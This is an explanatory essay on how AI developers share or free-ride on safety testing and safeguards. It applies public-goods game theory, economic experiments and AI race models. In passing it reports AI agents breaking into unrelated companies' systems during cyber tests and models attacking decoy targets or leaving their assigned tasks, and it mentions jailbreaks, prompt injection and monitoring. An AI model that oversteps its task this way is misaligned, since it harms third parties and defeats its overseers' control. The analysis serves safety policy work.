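# Free-riding and shared burdens in AI safety testing and safeguards across developers

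## What developers test and safeguard, and who benefits

AI developers test whether their models could cause serious harm, and they add safeguards to make that harm less likely. A developer is the company or group that trains a model and decides how to release it. The models covered here are general-purpose, with uses ranging from answering questions to writing software. A safety test, or evaluation, measures whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its protections work. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, checking user accounts, restricting access, or guarding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft.

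A developer pays for its own safety testing and safeguards, but much of the benefit goes to the public and to rival developers, who pay nothing towards them. Only some of this work carries over from one model to another, so whether a developer may rely on what others have done, or every developer must do the work itself, depends largely on which part of the work is involved.

### One model's path to release

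OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and wrote at some length about its preparations for the release, which makes the model a convenient example. It is not a typical one, because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks. That level calls for stronger safeguards than earlier models needed.

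OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction alone. To establish what Astra could do, staff ran ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Staff worried that the test material might have been in the training data, so they built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. Such tests require computing power and the time of people with rare skills.

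OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards as well. Users can sometimes "jailbreak" a model, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model doesn't refuse it. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted decoy targets around very hard tasks to see whether the model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

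Outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research, also tested Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the institute still saw the model step outside its assigned task in a minority of cases. OpenAI's score of zero came from a different test, but the contrast is a fair argument for having more than one tester. Outside testing takes time. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that when OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6, it limited access to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess the model's capabilities before the public launch in July.

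At release, OpenAI combined the model's trained refusals with classifiers, automatic filters that look for misuse. It set the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky, and initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

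After release, OpenAI continued to run a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can halt a task. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this covers all outside use in which Astra operates software tools, "with significant compute cost". A developer pays for a capability test once or a few times per model, but pays for monitoring every time someone uses the model.

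Delay may be the largest burden, and it is the hardest to quantify. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a long delay.

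### What can pass from one developer to another

Developers could in principle share test methods, test results, safeguard tools, and the running of safeguards. These four differ considerably, though people often speak of "sharing safety work" as if they were one thing.

Developers can use the same test method on any model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with ExploitBench and with ExploitGym, a related test that OpenAI has also used. Copying a good test costs much less than designing one, though each developer still has to run it. OpenAI worries about contamination. A widely known test may end up in every developer's training data, and a high score then means less. Test methods therefore need replacing, and someone has to pay for the new ones.

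A test result applies to the model tested. Anthropic found Opus 5 more capable at cyber tasks than its Opus 4.8 and less capable than its Mythos 5, but this does not show what OpenAI's Astra can do. Results for a single model also depend on the set-up. OpenAI obtained its published cyber scores for Astra with the wider access it gives approved defenders, not the settings ordinary customers get. Developers can still treat a rival's result as a warning. If one company's model can break into a hardened browser, another company with a model of similar strength has good reason to check whether its own model can too.

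Safeguard tools include filter designs, monitoring software and methods for training refusals. Other developers can use them but usually have to adapt them to their own models. For example, some of OpenAI's filters read a model's internal signals while it runs, so a developer whose model has different internals would have to train a new filter.

Running safeguards is the least shareable of the four. A filter protects only the service that runs it, so OpenAI's filters do not screen requests sent to another company's model. Protection can differ even between two services built on one model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2 and to organisations that pass its checks as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. One company could run filters for another under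 contract, but it would have to process the other company's traffic and either bear the computing cost or charge for it.

### Public goods, club goods, externalities and free-riding

Economists classify goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether the provider can exclude those who don't pay. An evaluator's working day is a private good by both criteria, because a day spent on one model can't be spent on another, and the employer decides how the evaluator spends it.

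A *public good* is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot easily withhold from those who do not pay. A published test method comes close, although contamination makes it less useful. A *club good* can also be shared without being used up, but its members can exclude outsiders. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. If the partners kept the ratings and the underlying attacks to themselves, they would have a club good.

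An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody who had no part in the decision. Safety testing can produce both. While taking the ExploitGym test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models acting on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with the test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Google, Meta and Anthropic, several of them during cybersecurity tests. On the benefit side, OpenAI found two unknown software flaws while testing Astra and began reporting them to the software's maintainers. The software's users will be safer without having paid for the test.

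*Free-riding* means benefiting from a good that others provide while contributing less than one's share, or nothing. A developer that does no jailbreak research of its own and waits for rivals to publish theirs is free-riding. If enough developers wait, nobody does the research. Copying a published method does no harm in itself, since wide use is what makes the method valuable.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere applied these ideas to AI. They observe that the inputs to safety work, such as computing power, money and skilled people, are scarce and easy to keep from others, while the knowledge it produces tends to spread. A company therefore bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to invest less in the hope of benefiting from what others do. They expect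 total investment to fall below the level that would be best for society. They reason by analogy with climate and public health, not from figures on what developers spend, so their argument gives little indication of how large the shortfall would be.

Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety work makes models more capable. Better ways of seeing inside a model, for example, may help its overseers but also help its developer build a stronger one. This gives companies and governments a competitive reason to keep such work secret, so some safety knowledge that could be a public good never becomes one. Blomquist and colleagues think testing protocols, content monitoring and procedures for handling incidents are fairly easy to separate from capability research. They are less hopeful about separating research on making models follow human intentions, or tests that themselves need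 advanced AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, discusses market failures mainly in terms of harm to third parties. A company has less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when people use a system to make sexual images of someone without consent, the harm falls on the victim and does not appear in the developer's accounts. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. The report notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

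Externalities and free-riding are separate problems. A developer with no rivals could still harm strangers and ignore it, whereas free-riding takes at least two developers. The remedies also differ. Making a developer pay for the damage its model does would deal with much of the externality, but would do little about a company that waits for others to invent the safety methods it needs.

### What the developer gets back

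Developers do more safety work than one would expect if they captured none of the benefit, partly because some of it protects paying customers. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at resisting prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack the model, and is less likely to delete data or make unauthorised transactions. A business that gives a model access to its own files will pay for these protections, so they don't create a public-good problem.

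Developers can also benefit from a reputation for safety. An investment analyst, in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, calls safety "central to its brand". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practice attracts talented staff, and sometimes customers, until rivals feel they have to match it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei has an interest in promoting this account, but the mechanism is plausible. It works against free-riding because a company cannot gain a reputation for care by relying on other companies' precautions.

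Avoiding incidents is another private benefit. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a third party, but OpenAI also lost two weeks of certain training and had to rebuild its controls. Lower legal liability should be a benefit too, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firms that build on the model, and the users. A developer that doubts it will ever lose a lawsuit gains little from reducing its liability.

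Outsiders can't easily tell whether these returns make up for what developers lose. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a piece in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company can verify the six-week delay, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates. But it also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, with a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure deserves more weight than an essay. The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is very weak evidence either way.

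Developers seem to benefit most from testing and safeguards that prevent harm to themselves or their customers, and least from those that prevent harm to strangers who could not trace it back to the developer.

### Two starting positions

One view is that every developer should fully test and safeguard its own models. Amodei comes close to this view for frontier companies, which build the most capable models. He proposes laws that would require each of them to assess the risks before training or using a new model internally, and to submit to testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. The laws would also let regulators block a release. One argument for this approach is that a test result applies to one model and a filter to one service. Another concerns responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a shared good may dilute the accountability of the leading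 developers, who have the most power to prevent harm. Amodei's company also has a commercial stake, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being careful alone.

The opposing view is that developers may divide the duties, and that making every developer do everything wastes effort. Skilled evaluators and computing power are scarce, and a team that rebuilds a test its rival has already published could have used them to build one that nobody has. Blomquist and colleagues lend this some support by suggesting that resources be concentrated on hard technical problems whose solutions everyone could use. How far one developer's effort can substitute for another's depends on how the efforts combine, especially whether the least careful developer determines everyone's level of safety.

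The case for dividing the work looks good at first for test methods and safeguard tools, but poor for running safeguards. The harder disagreement is over test results. Suppose a developer has a new model that closely resembles one that has already passed. The developer can pay to run all the tests again, or it can try to show that the two models are similar enough for the old result to apply, which will also require some testing.

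## How separate efforts add up

Economists traditionally assumed that efforts toward a public good add up, so two developers who each do half the work get the same result as one that does all of it. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that other rules matter in practice. Under a *weakest-link* rule, the group gets only as much as its least active member provides, while under a *best-shot* rule it gets as much as its most active member provides. Other public goods are *threshold* goods, which don't exist until enough members have contributed.

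A small example makes the differences easier to see. Five identical developers each decide whether to contribute to some piece of safety work, without knowing what the others will do. Contributing costs 3, in whatever unit one likes. A developer that abstains pays nothing, and nobody can stop it from enjoying the result. The benefit depends on the rule:

- Sum: each contribution gives every developer 1.
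- Weakest link: every developer gets 5 if all five contribute, and otherwise nothing.
- Best shot: every developer gets 5 if at least one contributes.
- Threshold: every developer gets 5 if at least three contribute.

If all five contribute, each developer gets a benefit of 5 under any of these rules, or 2 after subtracting its cost. The rules differ only when some developers abstain. The table shows how much a developer gains or loses by contributing rather than abstaining, depending on how many of the other four contribute.

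| Others contributing | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot | Threshold of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| 1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | +2 | −3 | −3 |

The entry is +2 where the developer's contribution decides whether anybody gets the benefit, because the developer gives up 3 to gain 5, and −3 where its contribution changes nothing. So, outside the sum case, a developer should contribute only if it thinks its contribution has more than a 3/5 chance of being decisive. Most of the results below follow from this condition.

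An outcome is *stable* (in game theory, a Nash equilibrium) if no developer could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

### Sum: every contribution helps a little

Under the sum rule, a developer that contributes gives up 3 and gets 1 back, a net loss of 2. Its contribution also gives 1 to each of the other four developers, so the group gains 5 in total for the 3 given up. If all five contribute, each ends up with 5 − 3 = 2. If one then drops out, it still gets 4 from the others' contributions and gives up nothing, so it ends up with 4 instead of 2. The other four are left with 4 − 3 = 1 each.

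Each developer does better by dropping out, whatever the others do. The only stable outcome is therefore that nobody contributes and everybody gets 0, even though all five would prefer that everybody contribute. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they talk about free-riding.

Collecting jailbreaks is roughly this kind of task. Each developer's staff will find some wordings that the others miss, and adding them to a shared collection improves everybody's tests. The fit isn't exact, because the finds overlap and later contributions add less than earlier ones. But no single developer's finds are essential or sufficient, so each developer has the same reason to hold back.

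### Weakest link: all five must contribute

If each household on a low-lying island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the island has a weakest-link problem, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch. With this structure, the five-developer example has two stable outcomes. If everybody contributes, each developer gets 5 − 3 = 2, and one that drops out loses the whole benefit and gets 0, so nobody wants to drop out. If nobody contributes, a developer that starts alone loses 3 and gains nothing, so nobody wants to start.

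Free-riding in the ordinary sense is impossible here, because a developer that abstains destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy. The difficulty is confidence. Suppose a developer thinks that each of the other four will contribute with probability *p*, independently of one another. The chance that all four do so is *p*⁴, so the expected benefit of contributing is 5*p*⁴, and this has to exceed the cost:

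5*p*⁴ > 3, so *p*⁴ > 0.6, so *p* > 0.88.

A developer that considers each rival 80% likely to contribute should stay out, since its expected benefit is only about 2.05 (5 × 0.8⁴). At 90%, the expected benefit is about 3.28 and it should join. The necessary confidence rises with the size of the group, from 60% with two developers to over 94% with ten.

Filters against a particular kind of misuse, such as breaking into computer systems, come close to this case if the developers' models are equally capable and equally easy to obtain. A misuser then needs only one unfiltered model, so four developers who filter would spend 12 between them and prevent very little. This is the clearest argument for making every developer filter, but it depends on whether misusers actually move to the unfiltered model, which is an empirical question. If moving takes time or leaves them with a weaker model, four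 filters out of five still prevent some misuse. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, places such "weaker-link" cases between the sum and Hirshleifer's extreme.

Since all five developers want the same outcome, one might expect them to find it easily. van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with groups of 14 to 16 people. Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. According to Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, the payment per round in dollars was

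0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each person earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. The groups usually played ten rounds. They could not talk, and they learned the lowest choice after each round.

In the first round, 31% chose 7 and only about 2% chose 1. But in a group of some 15 people, one cautious player is enough to bring the minimum down, and the others then learn to protect themselves by choosing lower numbers. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that after the third round the minimum was 1 in all seven groups. By contrast, 12 of the 14 pairs who stayed together reached the top level. The experimenters also removed the penalty for choosing more than the minimum. Devetag and Ortmann recount in *When and Why?* that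 groups then moved quickly to the top level, but sank to the bottom again when the penalty returned.

It is hard to tell from these results how a group of five would do. In the experiments that Weber collects, the minimum effort in the fifth round was 7 in 18% of three-person groups and 1 in 37% of them. It was 1 in 80% of six-person groups and in all groups of eight or more. Devetag and Ortmann think the early experiments gave too gloomy an impression. They argue that coordination failure is the exception, and that groups do better with more rounds, smaller steps between effort levels, a larger reward for success, or two-way communication. Weber, however, notes that large groups have trouble even when they can talk.

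AI developers can talk to each other, and they have much more at stake than a dollar a round. But the experimental subjects had the important advantage of being told the lowest effort in the group after every round, whereas no developer has an equally reliable figure for how well its rivals filter or test.

### Best shot: one contributor is enough

If one developer contributes under the best-shot rule, it gets 5 − 3 = 2 and the other four get 5 each. The contributor won't drop out, because it would then get 0. None of the others will join, because they would lose 3 and gain nothing. There are five such stable outcomes, one for each possible contributor, and each gives the group a total of 25 − 3 = 22. The developers agree that one of them should do the work, but each prefers that another do it.

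Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this situation and linked it to emergencies in which each bystander leaves it to the others to help. If the developers are identical and can't communicate, none of them is the obvious volunteer. In the remaining stable outcome, each developer contributes with the same probability, set so that none of them would do better by contributing more or less often.

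Let *q* be the probability that a given developer abstains. A developer that contributes gets 2 for certain. One that abstains gets 5 unless all four others abstain too, which happens with probability *q*⁴. For the two choices to be equally good,

2 = 5(1 − *q*⁴), so *q*⁴ = 3/5 = 0.6, so *q* = 0.88.

Each developer therefore contributes with a probability of about 12%. The chance that all five abstain is *q*⁵ = 0.6 × 0.88, or about 53%. Exactly one contributes only 36% of the time, and two or more contribute and duplicate the work about 11% of the time. Diekmann (1993) gives the general formula *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N*−1)), where *K* is the cost, *U* the benefit and *N* the number of players.

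The weakest-link case also gave 0.88, because both calculations find the point at which a developer has a 60% chance of being decisive. A developer is decisive here if none of the four others contribute, whereas in the weakest-link case it was decisive if all four did.

Each developer's expected result in this uncoordinated outcome is 2, the same as if it had volunteered. The expected total is 10, compared with 22 when one developer does the work and the others know it. The chance that nobody acts rises from 36% with two developers to 53% with five, and approaches 60% as the group grows further. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that this chance still rises with group size if only one of several volunteers has to do the work. Experiments with real groups don't reliably show this pattern, so the 53% is better read as a warning about what can happen when developers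 don't communicate than as a forecast.

*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes, counterintuitively, that greater damage from failure makes the group more likely to get the good. In the five-developer example, if the benefit doubles from 5 to 10, *q*⁴ falls to 0.3 and the chance that nobody acts falls from 53% to about 22%.

Designing a test method is a clear best-shot task, because one published method can serve every developer until contamination makes it unreliable. A developer can sensibly rely on someone else to design it, provided someone else is actually doing so. Publicly announcing that work on a test is under way would take almost no effort and would remove most of the risk that every developer waits for another to act.

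Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Their players moved in sequence, and a player who can see that others have already contributed risks much less by contributing too. This helps explain why their results differ from the collapse that van Huyck and colleagues found under a weakest-link rule.

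### Threshold: three of the five are enough

Suppose exactly three developers contribute. Each contributor gets 5 − 3 = 2. If one dropped out, only two would be left, the benefit would disappear, and the developer that left would get 0. The two developers that don't contribute get 5 each, and each would get only 2 if it joined. No developer gains by changing its choice, so the outcome is stable. It is also stable for nobody to contribute, since a lone contributor would lose 3 and gain nothing. No other number is stable. With four or five contributors, any one of them could leave without ending the benefit and be 3 better off. With one or two, each contributor loses 3 and gets no benefit, so it would do better to stop.

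Three contributors give the group 25 − 9 = 16 in total, while five give it 25 − 15 = 10. The two abstainers therefore do not reduce supply, and making them contribute as well would waste 6. Their rivals may still resent them. The dispute is over which of the ten possible sets of three should bear the cost. One settlement is to share the cost of 9 equally, at 1.8 each. The two abstainers would each pay 1.8, split among the three contributors, and all five would end up with 3.2 each.

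Without some such arrangement, the group is worse off than under best shot. A developer's contribution is decisive only if exactly two of the other four contribute. If each does so with probability *p*, the chance of this is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², which is highest when *p* is one half, at 37.5%. That is below the 60% a contributor needs. So if the developers all make the same guess about one another, none of them should contribute, however optimistic the guess, and they instead have to agree on which three will.

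Suppose a joint testing laboratory publishes methods anybody can use and has a fixed start-up cost that three developers' fees would cover. It would open with three funders and gain little from a fourth, but it would not open with two.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied a collective threshold based on the total sum contributed rather than the number of contributors. Each group of six had to collect €120. Every player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group reached the target, players kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

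An equal share was €20 per player, or €2 a round. If everyone paid it, each player kept €20 for certain. If no one paid anything, each could expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%, so the target was clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment that reran the 90% version, reports that most of the original groups missed the target, and that even at 90% risk only about half reached it.

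The failures at lower risk are easy to explain, since paying wasn't obviously worthwhile. The failures at 90% are more troubling because the players knew the target, could easily work out the fair share, and lost most of their money by missing it. Each player could still hope that someone else would make up a shortfall, and over ten rounds of small payments the group could easily fall behind while each member waited.

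### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In all of these cases the players knew how much was enough, but developers doing safety work often don't. Nobody can say in advance how many hours of testing it will take to find a dangerous capability, or how many companies must share incident reports before a pattern of attacks becomes visible.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens cooperation because it makes each contribution less likely to be decisive. Suppose the number of contributors needed among the five developers is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Each additional contribution then raises the chance of success by one fifth, which is worth 5 × 1/5 = 1 to every developer, while the contributor gives up 3. These payoffs are the same as in the sum case, so the developers again face a prisoner's dilemma, and the only stable outcome is that nobody contributes.

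Much less uncertainty has the same effect. If the developers know that either three or four contributions are needed and think the two equally likely, the third and fourth contributions are each worth 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 to the developer making them, which is still less than 3. For three contributors to keep contributing, each must be at least 60% sure that the number needed is three.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found something close to this with 400 students playing in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pot, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each player €0.05. If the pot held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and announced how much they would give, but neither was binding.

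When the threshold was known to be 150, eight of ten groups reached it, and in the two that failed, a single player had given much less than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200. Of the 20 groups in this position, half also faced an uncertain loss. Sixteen of the 20 gave too little to reduce the risk of catastrophe at all, the other four cut it only to between 80% and 93%, and all 20 suffered the loss.

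The arithmetic explains most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 135, a player's own 15 chips cost €6 and save that player €15. If the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range costs €1 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also pays the buyer €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The ten players together get €2, so buying the chip benefits the group but leaves the buyer worse off.

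Uncertainty about the threshold also made people's promises less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less. These groups had proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold (about 166 chips against 152) but contributed about half as much (77 against 151). The most common choice was to contribute ten cheap chips, whereas the theory predicts that selfish players give nothing. Even so, ambitious joint targets are poor evidence of effort when nobody knows how much effort is required.

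With a known threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did much better than those of Milinski and colleagues. Barrett and Dannenberg stress that negotiators must be able to communicate. That is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the payoffs and the number of rounds also differed. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that developers may cooperate more if they agree on a definite standard than if they agree that the danger is grave. A standard of three independent test teams can be somewhat arbitrary and still give each team a reason to take part, though it would not make the models safe if five teams were needed.

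### When costs or benefits differ

Real developers differ in ways that can determine who contributes. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described a *privileged group*, in which at least one member gains so much from a public good that it would pay for the good alone.

Suppose the sum rule still applies, but one developer has many more customers than the others, so its own contribution brings it 4 instead of 1. It now gains 4 − 3 = 1 by contributing, whatever the rest do. The other four would still lose 2 by contributing, so they abstain and receive 1 each from the large developer's work. The same thing happens if the benefit remains 1 but one developer's better staff and tools reduce its cost of contributing to 0.5. In either case, only one of the five developers contributes, and it bears the whole cost.

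Under best shot, all five developers are privileged in Olson's sense, because each would gain 2 by doing the work alone. Diekmann (1993) describes the decision facing two or more such group members as a volunteer's dilemma. Differences in cost help when they leave fewer developers with a reason to volunteer. If the work costs one developer 3 and each of the others 6, only the first can gain from doing it, so it is clear who will volunteer. If it costs the others 4, any of the five could still end up as the sole contributor. The developer with the lowest cost is the natural choice, and the others might succeed in leaving the work to it, but it might also be waiting for one of them.

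Differences have the opposite effect in the weakest-link case, where the developer with the highest cost can block the benefit for everyone. Suppose contributing costs four of the developers 3 each and the fifth 6. The fifth would lose 1 even if everybody else contributed, so it abstains, and the others get nothing. If it joined, the four would gain 2 each. They could each give it 0.5, a total of 2, and all five would come out ahead. The four would gain 1.5 each and the fifth would gain 5 + 2 − 6 = 1. It can therefore be in the interest of careful developers to give a struggling rival their filters and help install them.

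For a threshold of three, the total cost is lowest when the three developers with the lowest costs contribute. But any three whose costs are below 5 can form a stable outcome, so a group with higher costs may contribute instead.

In all these cases, a large or especially capable developer may do more than an equal share of the safety work even if no rule requires it. This is more complicated in models built specifically for AI competition, where a developer's safety work can also affect its chance of staying ahead.

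### Getting a group to move

When a group is stuck with nobody contributing, changing the terms is sometimes enough to fix it. An *assurance contract* is a promise to contribute that takes effect only if enough others make the same promise. In the weakest-link case, the contract would bind all five developers if all five sign, and otherwise bind none. A developer that signs gets 2 if everybody else signs and 0 if anybody refuses. Because it can no longer lose 3, it doesn't have to be 88% confident in each of its rivals, and signing is worthwhile if there is any chance that they will all sign.

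The same contract works under the sum rule if everybody believes the condition will hold. Each developer then chooses between 2, if all sign, and 0. But if one refuses, the other four would each get 4 − 3 = 1 by going ahead without it. That is more than 0, so they will be tempted to draw up a new contract for four, and the holdout would receive 4. A developer that foresees this will refuse to sign, and if several reason the same way, the agreement fails.

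For the threshold case, a contract that takes effect with three signatures protects each signer from paying for nothing. But it doesn't specify which three sign, and everybody would still rather be one of the two who stay out. Requiring all five to sign and pay 1.8 each removes the advantage of staying out, though the same doubt remains about whether three would go ahead anyway. All these contracts also need somebody to check that the signers have delivered, which is straightforward for money or published software but much harder for the quality of a company's internal testing.

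A group can also start small. Weber had 12 people play a version of the minimum-effort game, beginning with two players and adding the others on a schedule that everybody knew. Several groups whose newcomers had seen the earlier results grew to 12 with a minimum above 1, in some cases at the top level of 7. No group did this if it began with 12 players or if its newcomers had not seen the earlier results. Two or three developers might likewise establish a practice, publish how well they keep to it, and admit others gradually. The comparison is weaker for misuse filters, because the two starting players in Weber's game depended only on each other, while two developers with excellent filters are still exposed to misuse of every unfiltered model outside their agreement.

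In *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) raised effort another way, by having pairs of seven-person groups compete. Only the group with the higher minimum effort was paid. By the tenth round the average minimum was 4.1, compared with about 2.2 in groups that did not compete. A milder version, which paid everybody and gave the winners a bonus, also raised effort. These results give little support for using competition among individual developers to raise effort, because the experiment rewarded members of a group for succeeding together. They would be more relevant to two rival safety consortia.

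A few early contributors can change whether contributing is worthwhile for the rest, as Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal explained in their 2003 work on *interdependent security*. Their best-known example is an airline that screens its own baggage but also accepts transferred bags from airlines that may not screen theirs. Its own screening doesn't protect it from dangerous transferred bags, so the less carefully its partners screen, the less it gains from screening.

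Suppose each of the five developers can pay 3 to secure its systems, and that a break-in would cost it 10. Without protection, the chance of a direct break-in is 40%, so stopping it is worth up to 4. But each unprotected rival adds a separate 10% chance that intruders get in anyway, for example through a contractor that the companies share. Protection is useful only if that doesn't happen. With *k* unprotected rivals, it is worth 4 × 0.9*ᵏ*:

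- four unprotected rivals: 2.62
- three: 2.92
- two: 3.24
- one: 3.60
- none: 4.00

Protection costs 3. It is worth 2.62 to a developer when no other developer has it, so nobody buys it, and 4 when all the others have it, so nobody gives it up. Now suppose a government or a large customer persuades two developers to buy protection by paying them. Each of the other three then has only two unprotected rivals, which makes protection worth 3.24 to it, so it buys too. The first two then have good reason to keep their protection even if the payments stop.

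Persuading only one would not have led the others to follow, since they would still have valued protection at 2.92, below its price of 3. Tipping also requires the developer itself to suffer much of the damage. If most of the harm from a break-in fell on strangers, so that the developer lost 7 instead of 10, protection would be worth at most 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 to it, and it would not pay 3 even if all four rivals were already secure.

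## Formal models of AI developers that differ in capability and incentive

In the five-developer examples, a developer that contributed lost a fixed amount and its rivals lost nothing. An AI developer that spends time and computing power on safety may also fall behind its rivals, because those resources could have gone into a stronger model or an earlier release. Its rivals gain from the delay and may respond to it. Several published formal models are meant to represent these effects. Some cover developers racing each other, and others cover a developer and the companies that build products on its AI model.

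### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take, and taking fewer helps it finish first. The paper concludes that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill in winning the race. It also finds that the danger rises as the teams know more about each other.

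A simplified race in the same spirit shows how this can happen. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

- Each team has a skill level between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely.
- All teams choose a safety level between 0 and 1 at the same time. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster. Everybody else gets 0, whatever happens.

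A larger *m* means that skill counts for more compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *x*, its expected payoff falls by *x*/*n* because a win is more likely to end in disaster. But its chance of winning rises by *x*/*m*, which adds *sx*/*m* to that payoff. The two effects balance when *s* = *m*/*n*.

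If every team knows every team's skill, the second-best team can win only by being faster, so competition drives its safety level to zero. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead in skill allows. On average, the gap between the best two of *n* teams is *m*/(*n* + 1), which is smaller than *m*/*n*.

| Average risk of disaster | Skills unknown | Skills known to all |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *m* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
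| Five teams, *m* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, *m* = 0.5 | 75% | 83% |
| Five teams, *m* = 0.5 | 90% | 92% |

Enmity is at its maximum here because a team gains nothing from a rival's safe AI. If a team valued a rival's safe success almost as much as its own, it would have little reason to skimp on safety.

All of this depends on the first AI being so powerful that finishing second is worth far less than finishing first. Such a race also has no customers who refuse to buy an unsafe product, and no second chance after a minor accident.

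### When careful development needs cooperation

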